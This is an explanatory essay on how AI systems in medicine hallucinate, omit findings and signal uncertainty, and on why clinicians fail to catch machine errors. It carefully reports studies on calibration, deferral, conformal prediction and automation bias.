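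These rates count a true claim with the wrong source as a hallucination, so they don't mean that a third of what Claude Opus 4.5 wrote was false. Fan and colleagues also chose questions that call for little-known details. For an easier benchmark on topics that are well documented online, they cite a rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family without search. The automated judge is also imperfect, agreeing with two human annotators on 88% of decisions about content in a check of about 120 claims.

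Fan and colleagues also found that errors accumulated during a conversation, with between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer recurring in later answers. Models declined to answer more often when asked about something entirely made up than about something real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suspect this is because obscure facts appear in the training data just enough for a model to attempt a guess.

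Newer models don't do clearly better on every test. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against artificial worlds whose contents its developers control. On its 12 hardest settings, GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 17.1% of cases on average and Claude Opus 4.6 in 17.8%, both with reasoning switched on, compared with 15.5% for OpenAI's older o3. Rates varied widely between settings; Claude Opus 4.6's was zero in one and 46% in another. The developers picked these settings because many models did badly on them, so the models might rank differently on the whole benchmark.

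### Measured rates in clinical notes

Hallucination rates are much lower when a model only has to write up material it is given. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries of medical consultations. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from 18 versions of the system and found hallucinations in 1.47%, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They judged 44% of those hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. The risk for a whole note is higher than the rate per sentence, with about a one in four chance of at least one hallucination in a 20-sentence note if errors occur independently.

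Summarising a long hospital record is harder. An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues evaluated a tool built into Epic's record system at seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a company's account of the preprint, gives the main results. The researchers split the summaries into single factual statements and used an automated detector to compare them with the record. The detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, or about seven in a typical summary of 60 statements.

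That figure depends on the detector's accuracy. The detector agreed with physicians on about 97% of the statements in a validation set, but the set contained just five summaries and 295 statements. Assuming the same proportion held throughout, the true rate would be nearer 9% if the nine or so disagreements were all false alarms, and nearer 15% if they were all misses. The source also doesn't give the share of these errors that could have harmed a patient. Detector error alone can't explain the gap between 1.47% and 11.79%, but the two studies differ in the tool, the task, the size of the unit they counted and who did the counting, so the figures can't be used to rank the two systems.

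The Epic tool's output also varied from one run to the next. Of 385 pairs, each made up of a summary and its regenerated version, only 37.9% matched in meaning. Two physicians who generate a summary for the same patient may therefore start from different accounts. In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking.

### Planted errors

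All of these studies assume that the source is correct. Real records contain mistakes, such as a diagnosis copied from another patient's chart, and a good assistant should question them. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested this with 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a non-existent laboratory test or disease. The software vendor Respan (2026) summarises the results. Six language models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 65.9% of cases overall and 83% in the worst condition. A one-line warning in the prompt reduced the overall rate to 44.2%. In a follow-up, GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, at 65% compared with 53%.

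When a model accepts a fictitious blood test, its output is false but matches the record, so a checker that only compares the two would miss the error. The rates apply to cases written to trap the models, and most real records don't contain an invented disease. But they suggest that a model will seldom catch errors in a record unless somebody tells it to look for them, and that it will often miss them even then.

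### Omissions

Asgari and colleagues found that omissions, at 3.45%, were more common than hallucinations. In daily use the difference can be larger. Stanford University (2026) describes a ten-week pilot that began in August 2025 on a 24-bed hospital unit. Each morning, 11 physicians received AI-drafted discharge summaries for their patients, which they could use or ignore. They gave safety feedback on 100 drafts. TechTarget reports that they noted omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. Some of those inaccuracies would probably count as hallucinations in other studies. The physicians rated 88% of the unedited drafts as having no potential for harm, and independent reviewers cleared the only one rated likely to cause moderate harm.

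Many of the omissions resulted from the timing of the draft or from missing data rather than from the quality of the model's writing. According to epocrates, a medical information service, some concerned events that happened after the system had written its draft overnight. Others concerned laboratory and pathology results that were stored outside the clinical notes, which the model never received. The rest were details that the model had not treated as important. A more capable model might fix the last problem, but fixing the first two requires changing when the system writes its draft and what data it receives.

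Limits on input can cause much larger omissions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an early Epic summariser at UC San Diego Health that used the original GPT-4. It drew only on certain types of note, and its input and output were limited to a combined 8,192 tokens (chunks of text), or roughly 6,000 words. The Epic tool that Bodanki and colleagues tested used an average of 5.8% of the available notes, according to Yesil Science. Hospital notes often repeat each other, so this doesn't mean that 94% of the useful information was missing. But a physician can't tell from the summary what the unused notes contained.

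A model can also leave out a danger that it has in front of it because the instructions point elsewhere. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology cases that each described a lung nodule together with a life-threatening finding, such as air trapped under pressure around a lung. Four models received every case with different instructions. When the prompt asked for all clinically significant findings, they reported the dangerous one almost every time. When it asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the rates fell:

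| Model | Dangerous finding reported when asked about the nodule |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

A third prompt told the models to report only the nodule, and none of them mentioned the other finding, as instructed. The omissions after the request for a work-up are more worrying because that request doesn't forbid anything, and a physician who asked a colleague the same question would expect to hear about a collapsing lung. The study has weaknesses. One author wrote it, the cases were artificial, and language models judged the answers, with the author checking a sample. The two weakest models were also old by 2026, and Shin reports that one of the other models, a flagship, kept mentioning the danger. Still, each model was compared with itself under different prompts, so inability to recognise the finding can't explain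 the difference.

If a hospital chose a nodule assistant by scoring its answers only on nodules, GPT-4o would get full marks for the answers that left out the emergency.

### Looking things up, and checking afterwards

The standard remedy for hallucination is retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a collection of trusted documents for passages related to the question, adds them to the model's input, and instructs the model to answer from them and cite them. The model then reads facts instead of recalling them, which helps most with obscure facts that training covered poorly. The search can also retrieve documents written after training ended.

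Retrieval can still fail at each step. The search may miss the relevant passage, and the model may then guess, since a search tool doesn't change the grading that rewards guessing. The search may also find the right document, but the model then adds details that aren't in it, the error *HalluHard* found most often. Commercial legal research tools fabricated between 17% and 33% of the time despite having retrieval, according to Magesh and colleagues (2025), cited by Naboulsi. Summarizing a patient's own record is an extreme case, because the model still adds details even though it already has the source.

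Developers can therefore add a second program that checks each claim against the documents. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) measured how well this works for questions about European heart guidelines. The researchers examined by hand all 606 claims that their checker had rejected:

| What the rejected claim turned out to be | Claims | Share |
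|---|---|---|
| A real hallucination | 284 | 47% |
| A mistake by the checker | 235 | 39% |
| A difference between sources | 50 | 8% |
| A difference between versions of a guideline | 37 | 6% |

Fewer than half of the warnings were right. A single run caught only 36% to 41% of the real hallucinations, although combining three runs raised this to 71% to 80%. A second checker agreed with the first on 74% of claims. The best result was for the claims that the system let through. In an expert review of 100 of them, the estimated share of undetected errors was about 3%, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. That is a useful reduction for a reference tool, but a 60-statement summary would still contain about two errors if the same rate applied.

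Some data is safer to display directly than to generate with a model. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a project in Taiwanese hospitals whose model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The team tightened the prompts and required nurses to confirm every note, but decided these steps did not protect enough against wrong numbers that look normal. It stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values instead, but kept it for summaries of radiology and examination reports.

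Knowing the patient helps a clinician check a draft by hand, but thorough checking is slow. Fan and colleagues' annotators took about ten hours to check some 120 claims, or five minutes each. Those claims came from research papers, and a drug dose takes far less time to look up, but even at 20 seconds per statement, checking a summary of 60 statements would take 20 minutes. Few physicians have that long for a document meant to save them time, and a polished draft may not prompt them to try. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that residents edited AI summaries less than physician-written ones, although senior doctors found more errors in the AI summaries.

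Checking a summary claim by claim also can't find omissions. Someone has to start from the record and look for what the summary lacks. Software can do part of this. In 24 of Shin's cases, a second model with an open-ended instruction to look for anything important recovered every finding that the first had left out, though real records are far longer and messier. A physician who has treated the patient all week will probably notice that the penicillin allergy is missing, but a doctor who takes over at night and has time to read only the summary probably won't.

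## Getting the system to signal its own uncertainty

A doctor without time to check all 60 statements in a summary might have time to check the five most likely to be false, if the system marked them. A scoring rule that penalises wrong answers gives developers a reason to build systems that abstain, which means declining to answer and passing the case to a person. But such a system also needs a measure that separates doubtful cases from safe ones. Researchers have proposed several, and each misses certain kinds of error.

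### Calibrated probabilities

The simplest measure of uncertainty is the probability that a model already computes. It is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the patients it scores at 80% have the condition. Many networks are overconfident. To correct this, developers take labelled cases held out of training and fit a curve from the model's raw scores to the share of patients at each score who had the condition. The curve converts each new raw score into a corrected probability. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression uses a stepped curve that never falls.

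The usual measure of success is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, the analyst sorts cases into bins by predicted probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and the actual frequency, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained five networks to tell malignant thyroid lumps from benign ones. Recalibration roughly halved the error of the networks' combined probability, from 0.029 to 0.014, which is an average gap of 1.4 percentage points.

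The systems in *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) give a verdict on an X-ray without a confidence score, so a hospital that buys one can't set a confidence threshold for it. The verdict can also change with the wording of the prompt.

### An abstention example

A system that produces a confidence score can answer when the score is above a threshold and otherwise refer the case to a person, which researchers call selective prediction. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) traces the theory to Chow, who formalised the trade-off between errors and refusals. Geifman and El-Yaniv later showed how to choose a threshold for a neural network so that, with high probability, the error rate on the cases it answers stays below a chosen limit.

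Suppose a calibrated murmur detector processes 1,000 patients:

| Average confidence in the answer | Patients | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 12 |
| 90% | 200 | 20 |
| 75% | 120 | 30 |
| 60% | 80 | 32 |
| All | 1,000 | 94 |

With a threshold of 85%, the system sends the bottom two groups, 200 patients in total, to a physician. These patients account for 62 of the 94 errors. The other 32 are confident errors, which nobody reviews. Raising the threshold to 95% sends 400 patients to the physician and leaves 12 confident errors. The physician finds an error in about one of every three patients at the first threshold, but in only one of every ten among the 200 patients that the higher threshold adds.

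The referred cases also tend to be hard for people. If the physician is right on 85% of the 200, 30 of them will still be wrong, and total errors fall from 94 to 62. If the physician is right on only 69%, the same as the model on these cases, the total stays at 94.

Sadib and colleagues tested a more elaborate policy on 5,000 thyroid images. Their system sent an image to a radiologist if its five networks disagreed too much or if the probability of cancer was in a middle range. Otherwise it recommended for or against a needle biopsy.

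| Result | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biopsy suggested | 14 | 429 | 443 |
| Biopsy recommended | 2,852 | 148 | 3,000 |
| Sent to a radiologist | 708 | 849 | 1,557 |
| Total | 3,574 | 1,426 | 5,000 |

The system made 162 errors on cases it did not refer. Of the patients affected, 148 had benign lumps and would have an unnecessary biopsy, which would probably correct the mistake. The other 14 had cancer and would not get a biopsy to catch the error. This is still a good result, although 71% of the lumps in the image collection were malignant, far more than in an ordinary clinic. Disagreement among the five networks predicted errors less well than the probability of the top answer.

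Referrals can be well targeted and still miss most failures. *SpatialUQ* (2026) describes a warning score for chest X-ray models. The score referred 1,091 images, or 4.3% of the test set. About 59% of these were failures, so reviewing them would have been a good use of a radiologist's time. But the score caught only 640 of the 6,399 failures in the set, or 10%.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold takes no account of whether the person will do better. Imagine 100 faint heart recordings and 100 recordings of crying children:

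| | Model is right | Physician is right |
|---|---|---|
| Faint recordings | 70% | 60% |
| Crying children | 80% | 95% |

The model alone gets 150 of the 200 recordings right. Its confidence is lower on the faint recordings, but referring those to the physician lowers the total to 140, because the physician detects faint murmurs even less reliably than the model does. Referring the recordings of crying children instead raises the total to 165.

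Learning to defer is a way to find the second arrangement automatically. For each training case, developers supply the recording, the true diagnosis and a physician's answer. They use these to train the system to estimate when the model is likely to be right and when the physician is. For a new recording, the system gives either a diagnosis or a referral, whichever is more likely to lead to a correct result. Developers can also subtract a penalty for the physician's time, so that the system refers a case only when the expected gain is large enough.

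The estimate of the physician's accuracy is based on past cases. If a new colleague takes over who is right for only 75% of crying children, the same referrals produce 145 correct answers, fewer than the model would get alone. Tiredness or a change in training can have the same effect. The hospital will also have trouble updating the estimate. Once the system is running, it records the physician's answers only on the cases it refers, so the data will not show if the physician gets much better at faint murmurs.

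### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A model can be very confident about inputs unlike any in its training data, such as an inflatable figure outside a car showroom. Developers can therefore add a detector that examines the input instead of the model's answer.

One common design takes the numbers that a network's later layers compute from an image and measures their distance from those of the nearest training images. If the distance is above a limit, the system refers the case. Developers might set the limit so that 5% of ordinary images exceed it and are referred needlessly. A knee X-ray sent by mistake to a chest model would probably be far over the limit.

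The detector still misses problems in inputs that look ordinary, such as inflated oximeter readings or rare combinations of familiar conditions. Conversely, the model may classify an unfamiliar image correctly. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) compared ways of measuring uncertainty in fetal ultrasound, where the main task was to identify which anatomical plane an image shows. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, networks trained to recognise the scanner were better at detecting changes in image characteristics but worse at picking out the images that the plane classifier would get wrong. A hospital might want both kinds of warning, with unfamiliar images flagged to the engineer who looks after the equipment and likely errors flagged to the clinician with the patient.

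### Conformal prediction

Instead of one answer with a probability, conformal prediction gives a list of answers that contains the true one with a probability of at least 1 − *α*. The user chooses *α*, so *α* = 0.1 gives a 90% guarantee. The method works with any classifier that produces scores:

1. Collect labelled cases that the model did not train on, say 99 patients.
2. Give each patient a "surprise" score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis.
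3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose surprise score would be 0.85 or less, meaning every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a new patient a 60% chance of pneumonia, 25% of heart failure, 10% of a blood clot in the lung and 5% of something else, the list contains only pneumonia and heart failure. The doctor can tell from a long list that the case is uncertain.

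The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the new patient's surprise score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the true diagnosis is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model produces longer lists. The 100 patients must be exchangeable, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the new one.

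Patients at another hospital are not exchangeable with those 99. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics. The guarantee held on new images from the same clinics but failed on images from two others. It also failed on images from the original clinics when the researchers changed only the proportion with tumours. Repeating the calibration with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored the guarantee, but every site needs its own labelled set.

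The failure can be large. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used business records from before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The lists were meant to contain the truth in 90% of cases. Their coverage, the share of cases in which they did, was 84% to 99.9% on validation cases but anywhere from 12% to 100% on later ones. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) moved five kidney disease models from Indian records to those of 97 patients in Boston, and coverage fell from 80–98% to 21–25%.

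Eniolade's test was extreme, because seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston and had to be filled in with typical Indian values. It doesn't show how often such a collapse would happen in practice, but it shows how little warning there can be. Two of the models still gave nearly every Boston patient a list with exactly one diagnosis, which a doctor would take as certainty, and about three in four of those diagnoses were wrong. Another model gave about half the patients an empty list, which a doctor would at least notice.

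Even without any shift, the 90% is an average across patients. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black. Coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for Black patients would satisfy the guarantee. In their own tests on seven skin conditions, the lists included the correct diagnosis more often than guaranteed for ordinary moles but less often for melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found a similar pattern in US hospital records, where standard conformal prediction met its overall target but had lower coverage in several clinically important groups.

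Coverage can also fall short in the cases where a warning matters most. In a test on everyday photographs, a tenth of them altered, *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) found that the standard method's prediction sets included the correct label 90% of the time overall, but less often than that for images on which the classifier was unreliable.

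Developers can calibrate each group separately if they have enough labelled cases. But the Boston X-ray collection has 180 combinations of sex, age, race and insurance, so 99 patients for each would come to nearly 18,000, and some combinations are rare.

Lists are also less informative when there are only two possible answers, such as benign and malignant. A system can meet a 90% guarantee by giving the right single answer to 80% of patients, both answers to 10% and the wrong one to 10%. It can also meet the guarantee by giving both answers to 90% and the wrong one to 10%, which is useless. Conformal prediction does not control which of these a hospital gets. Mehrtens and colleagues advise against using it to pick out the cases that are safe to automate, because the guarantee does not apply to single-answer lists alone. They recommend selective prediction instead.

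### Semantic entropy

Language models produce sentences instead of choosing from a fixed set of diagnoses, so it is harder to attach a probability to their answers. A model may divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", and appear uncertain about the capital of France even though all three answers mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) solves this by measuring disagreement in meaning.

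Their method asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it picks words. A second program then compares the answers and puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where each *p* is the share of answers in one cluster. Suppose a doctor asks for the usual dose of a drug. If seven answers mean 5 mg, two mean 10 mg and one means 50 mg, H is 0.80. If all ten agree, H is 0, and if all ten differ, it is 2.3. The system can withhold the answer or attach a warning when H is above a threshold.

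Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. When they paired a wrong answer with a right one, the wrong answer had higher semantic entropy in 79% of pairs, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers. Semantic entropy needs no examples of past errors, so it doesn't depend on new questions being like old ones. For longer texts, a program splits the text into single claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and has the model answer the questions again.

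*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the method requires a lot of computation. Farquhar and colleagues generated three new answers per question for long texts, so a summary of 60 statements would need at least 180 extra answers, plus comparisons between them. The clustering can also raise false alarms. In one of their examples, the program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers about when a television service began.

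A more serious problem is that the method detects inconsistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a model that gives the same wrong answer five times. The entropy is zero, just as it is for a well-known fact. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, likewise observe that detectors that compare repeated answers miss such errors. If a clinical assistant expands "FGC" to "female genital circumcision" every time, semantic entropy will not flag it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit from the start and aimed their method only at arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next.

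In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors where the model had the right knowledge. They picked trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them in a slightly different setting, such as a message in a child's voice asking for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong. The researchers chose the certainty threshold that best separated these wrong answers from the right ones, but 10% to 40% of the wrong answers still fell on the "certain" side. This happened with semantic entropy and with two measures based on the probability of the first word.

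Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make this worse. In one model, about a fifth of the wrong answers had a first-word probability of at least 0.5 before that training, and about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9 afterward. The models were openly available and had up to 27 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the leading commercial systems of 2026.

Errors that build on earlier errors may be especially hard to detect. Once a model has wrongly written that a patient had a heart attack in 2019, a false sentence about the treatment follows naturally, and repeated attempts may well agree on it. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared the first unsupported claim in a run with the unsupported claims that directly followed. Semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated attempts differ in meaning, was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims,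 which were nearly four times as numerous as the first ones. The preprint has a single author and this test used small models, but the mechanism is plausible and matters for any long document.

### Confidence at a new hospital

All of these measures are least dependable when a system meets cases it was not built for, which is when they would be most useful. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured confidence as the distance between a network's score and the threshold for reporting a finding. Across both networks and all sites, a correct finding had higher confidence than a false one in 61% to 69% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

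In Hanoi, one of the networks reported 1,160 findings, of which 656 were false. If radiologists had reviewed the 580 findings with the lowest confidence, they could have removed about 412 false ones. About 244 of the remaining 580 findings (42%) would still have been false. Confidence was therefore useful for choosing which findings to review, but radiologists could not have safely accepted the rest without review.

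Many products also display a heatmap of the areas that influenced the result, in the hope that a radiologist will notice when the model relied on the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether findings are more likely to be correct when the heatmap concentrates on the chest. Combining this measure with the model's confidence never meaningfully improved error detection, and it made detection worse for one network in Hanoi. The evidence for a false finding usually lies inside the chest, as it does for a true one. The study had no human readers, so it did not test whether radiologists benefit from the maps in other ways.

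Sadib and colleagues also tested their thyroid system on a second collection of images without changing any settings. Its AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.79, and its calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.190, so its probabilities were off by 19 percentage points on average. A strict version of the policy, meant to refer at least half of the images, referred 84%. This failure is relatively safe because a radiologist would see most of the cases and would soon complain about the workload.

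A model is more dangerous if it stays confident when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images under increasing cloud and blur. On clear images, discarding the 10% of answers the models were least confident in improved accuracy on the rest. The improvement shrank to nothing as conditions got worse, and for the most overconfident models it became negative, meaning they were more likely to discard a right answer than a wrong one. Satellite images differ greatly from medicine, but the same thing can happen to any classifier that makes confident errors.

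### What never reaches the reviewer

Suppose the murmur detector from the abstention example moves to a new hospital and becomes overconfident. Its spread of confidence is the same as before, but its accuracy falls from 98% to 90% in the top group and from 90% to 80% in the second. In the two groups that go to the physician, accuracy falls by only five percentage points. The threshold is still 85%.

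| | Original hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sent to the physician | 200 | 200 |
| Errors among them | 62 | 72 |
| Patients not sent | 800 | 800 |
| Errors among them | 32 | 100 |

The number of unreviewed errors has tripled, while the physician's workload is the same. The share of referred cases with an error has risen from 31% to 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in 200 patients, so the physician has no reason to suspect a problem. Because the model being checked also selects the cases for review, the 100 confident errors will go unreviewed, however skilled the physician is.

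Thresholds for reporting a finding can hide errors in the same way. At its home hospital, one of Chapagai and colleagues' networks reported 42% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs). With the same threshold at Stanford, it reported only one of 121 cases, although it still ranked patients with oedema well above most others. A radiologist who reviewed only the reported findings would not have looked at the other 120.

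A hospital can reduce this dependence by having a physician check a random sample of the cases that the system did not refer, without seeing the model's answers. In a sample of 100, the physician will find nine or more errors about 2% of the time at the original hospital and 89% of the time at the new one. This adds 50% to the work of reviewing the 200 referrals, and most of the extra work will be confirming correct answers.

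## Why people fail to notice machine errors

Most reviewers see the machine's answer, often before they have looked closely at the case, and it affects what they find. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. It lowers the catch rate, which is the share of the machine's errors that reviewers correct. A physician who instead checks a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's answers has to rely on their own judgement.

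### Following a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

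| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The usual explanation is anchoring. A person who starts from a suggested answer tends to adjust it too little, and to look for features that fit it rather than features that don't. The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated how serious a mammogram was.

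The table overstates the effect of the bad advice if the radiologists would have misread some of those 12 mammograms anyway. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with reading without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. But frequent errors should also have made the radiologists more suspicious, so it isn't obvious that they would catch a larger share of a more accurate system's errors.

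Doctors may be no more likely to accept wrong advice from a machine than from a colleague. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was correct for six of them and wrong for two. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The stated source did not significantly affect the accuracy of their diagnoses. Radiologists did about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38% better.

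On the two X-rays with wrong advice, 28% of the radiologists got both diagnoses wrong and 28% rejected the advice both times. Among the other doctors, the figures were 42% and 17%. Gaube and colleagues took this as a sign that some doctors are consistently more susceptible to wrong advice than others, but the radiologists' results are close to what chance would produce. If each radiologist had a 50% chance of resisting wrong advice each time, 25% would fail twice and 25% would succeed twice. Two cases per doctor are too few to tell whether a hospital could pick out reliable monitors, and none of the personal traits the researchers measured predicted who would follow wrong advice.

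Experience may protect people better against false alarms than against other errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked a harmless vessel, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The share stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each of these figures comes from only 30 readings.

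People can also catch a larger share of errors in practice than in these experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. The clinicians therefore caught three in four errors, a much larger share than the radiologists caught with mammograms, perhaps because heart tracings are quick to check.

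### Searching less when the machine is silent

A machine can also mislead people by not marking something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases unaided, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The cases included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers was 71% without the tool and 39% with it.

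Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. In these cases, their gaze settled on a point 0.44 times a second with the tool and 0.47 times without it, and stayed there for an average of 0.54 seconds with the tool and 0.56 without it. These changes seem too small to explain the whole drop in sensitivity. Readers probably also looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the tool had not marked them.

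The tool's false alarms did not make readers less accurate. On healthy cases where the tool had wrongly marked an area, readers' specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. In one such case, six of the ten readers marked a false finding when working alone, but only two did with the tool. The tool shows a score beside each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. Chen and colleagues therefore advise vendors to focus on missing fewer cancers without adding many more marks, because readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on unmarked ones. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the 39% does not estimate how often readers would catch the tool's false marks in ordinary screening.

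### Attention and time on watch

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) distinguishes automation bias, which appears when the machine gives wrong advice, from complacency, which appears when the machine fails to give advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

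Paying less attention to a reliable machine can be sensible. A nurse might have time for 20 checks an hour, where one in 20 checks of a patient's drip finds a problem and one in 500 checks of an automated monitor finds an error. Moving ten checks an hour from the drips to the monitor would catch one more monitor error every 50 hours, but miss a drip problem every two hours. If the monitor then develops a fault and begins to fail once in 20 checks, the nurse should check it as often as the drips, but someone who rarely checks the monitor will be slow to discover the fault. Experiments in which participants have nothing to do except review the machine's output probably underestimate this delay.

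Attention also declines over time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial and report when it made an occasional double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. It matters for someone supervising a self-driving car because a danger may be visible for only a few seconds. It is less clear how far the decrement applies to reading scans. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in vigilance experiments the signal soon disappears, while a radiologist can look at an image for as long as necessary.

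### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Even a fully alert person misses more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports the experiment that first showed this, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Targets are even rarer in breast screening, which finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North America.

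Signal detection theory explains how this can happen without any loss of skill. Suppose that each image gives the reader some level of suspicion, which we can place on a scale. Levels for healthy patients are spread around an average of 0 and levels for patients with cancer around an average of *d′*, both in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The distance *d′* measures the reader's ability to tell the two apart. The reader reports cancer when the suspicion is above a threshold *c*, so

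share of cancers missed = Φ(c − d′)

share of healthy patients wrongly reported = 1 − Φ(c)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. The table shows a reader with a *d′* of 3 who uses two different thresholds:

| Threshold *c* | Cancers missed | Healthy patients wrongly reported | Errors per 1,000 if half have cancer | Errors per 1,000 if 1% have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
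| 1.5 | 7% | 7% | 67 | 67 |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 157 | 9 |

The reader is equally skilled in both rows. When cancer is common, the lower threshold produces fewer errors, but when it is rare, the higher one does, because almost all the patients are healthy and even a small false alarm rate adds up. A reader who wants to be right as often as possible will therefore raise the threshold as cancer becomes rarer. The threshold that minimises total errors is

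c = d′ / 2 + ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

where *p* is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, this gives 3.03, and the reader would miss about half of the cancers. The people in Wolfe's experiment did not go that far.

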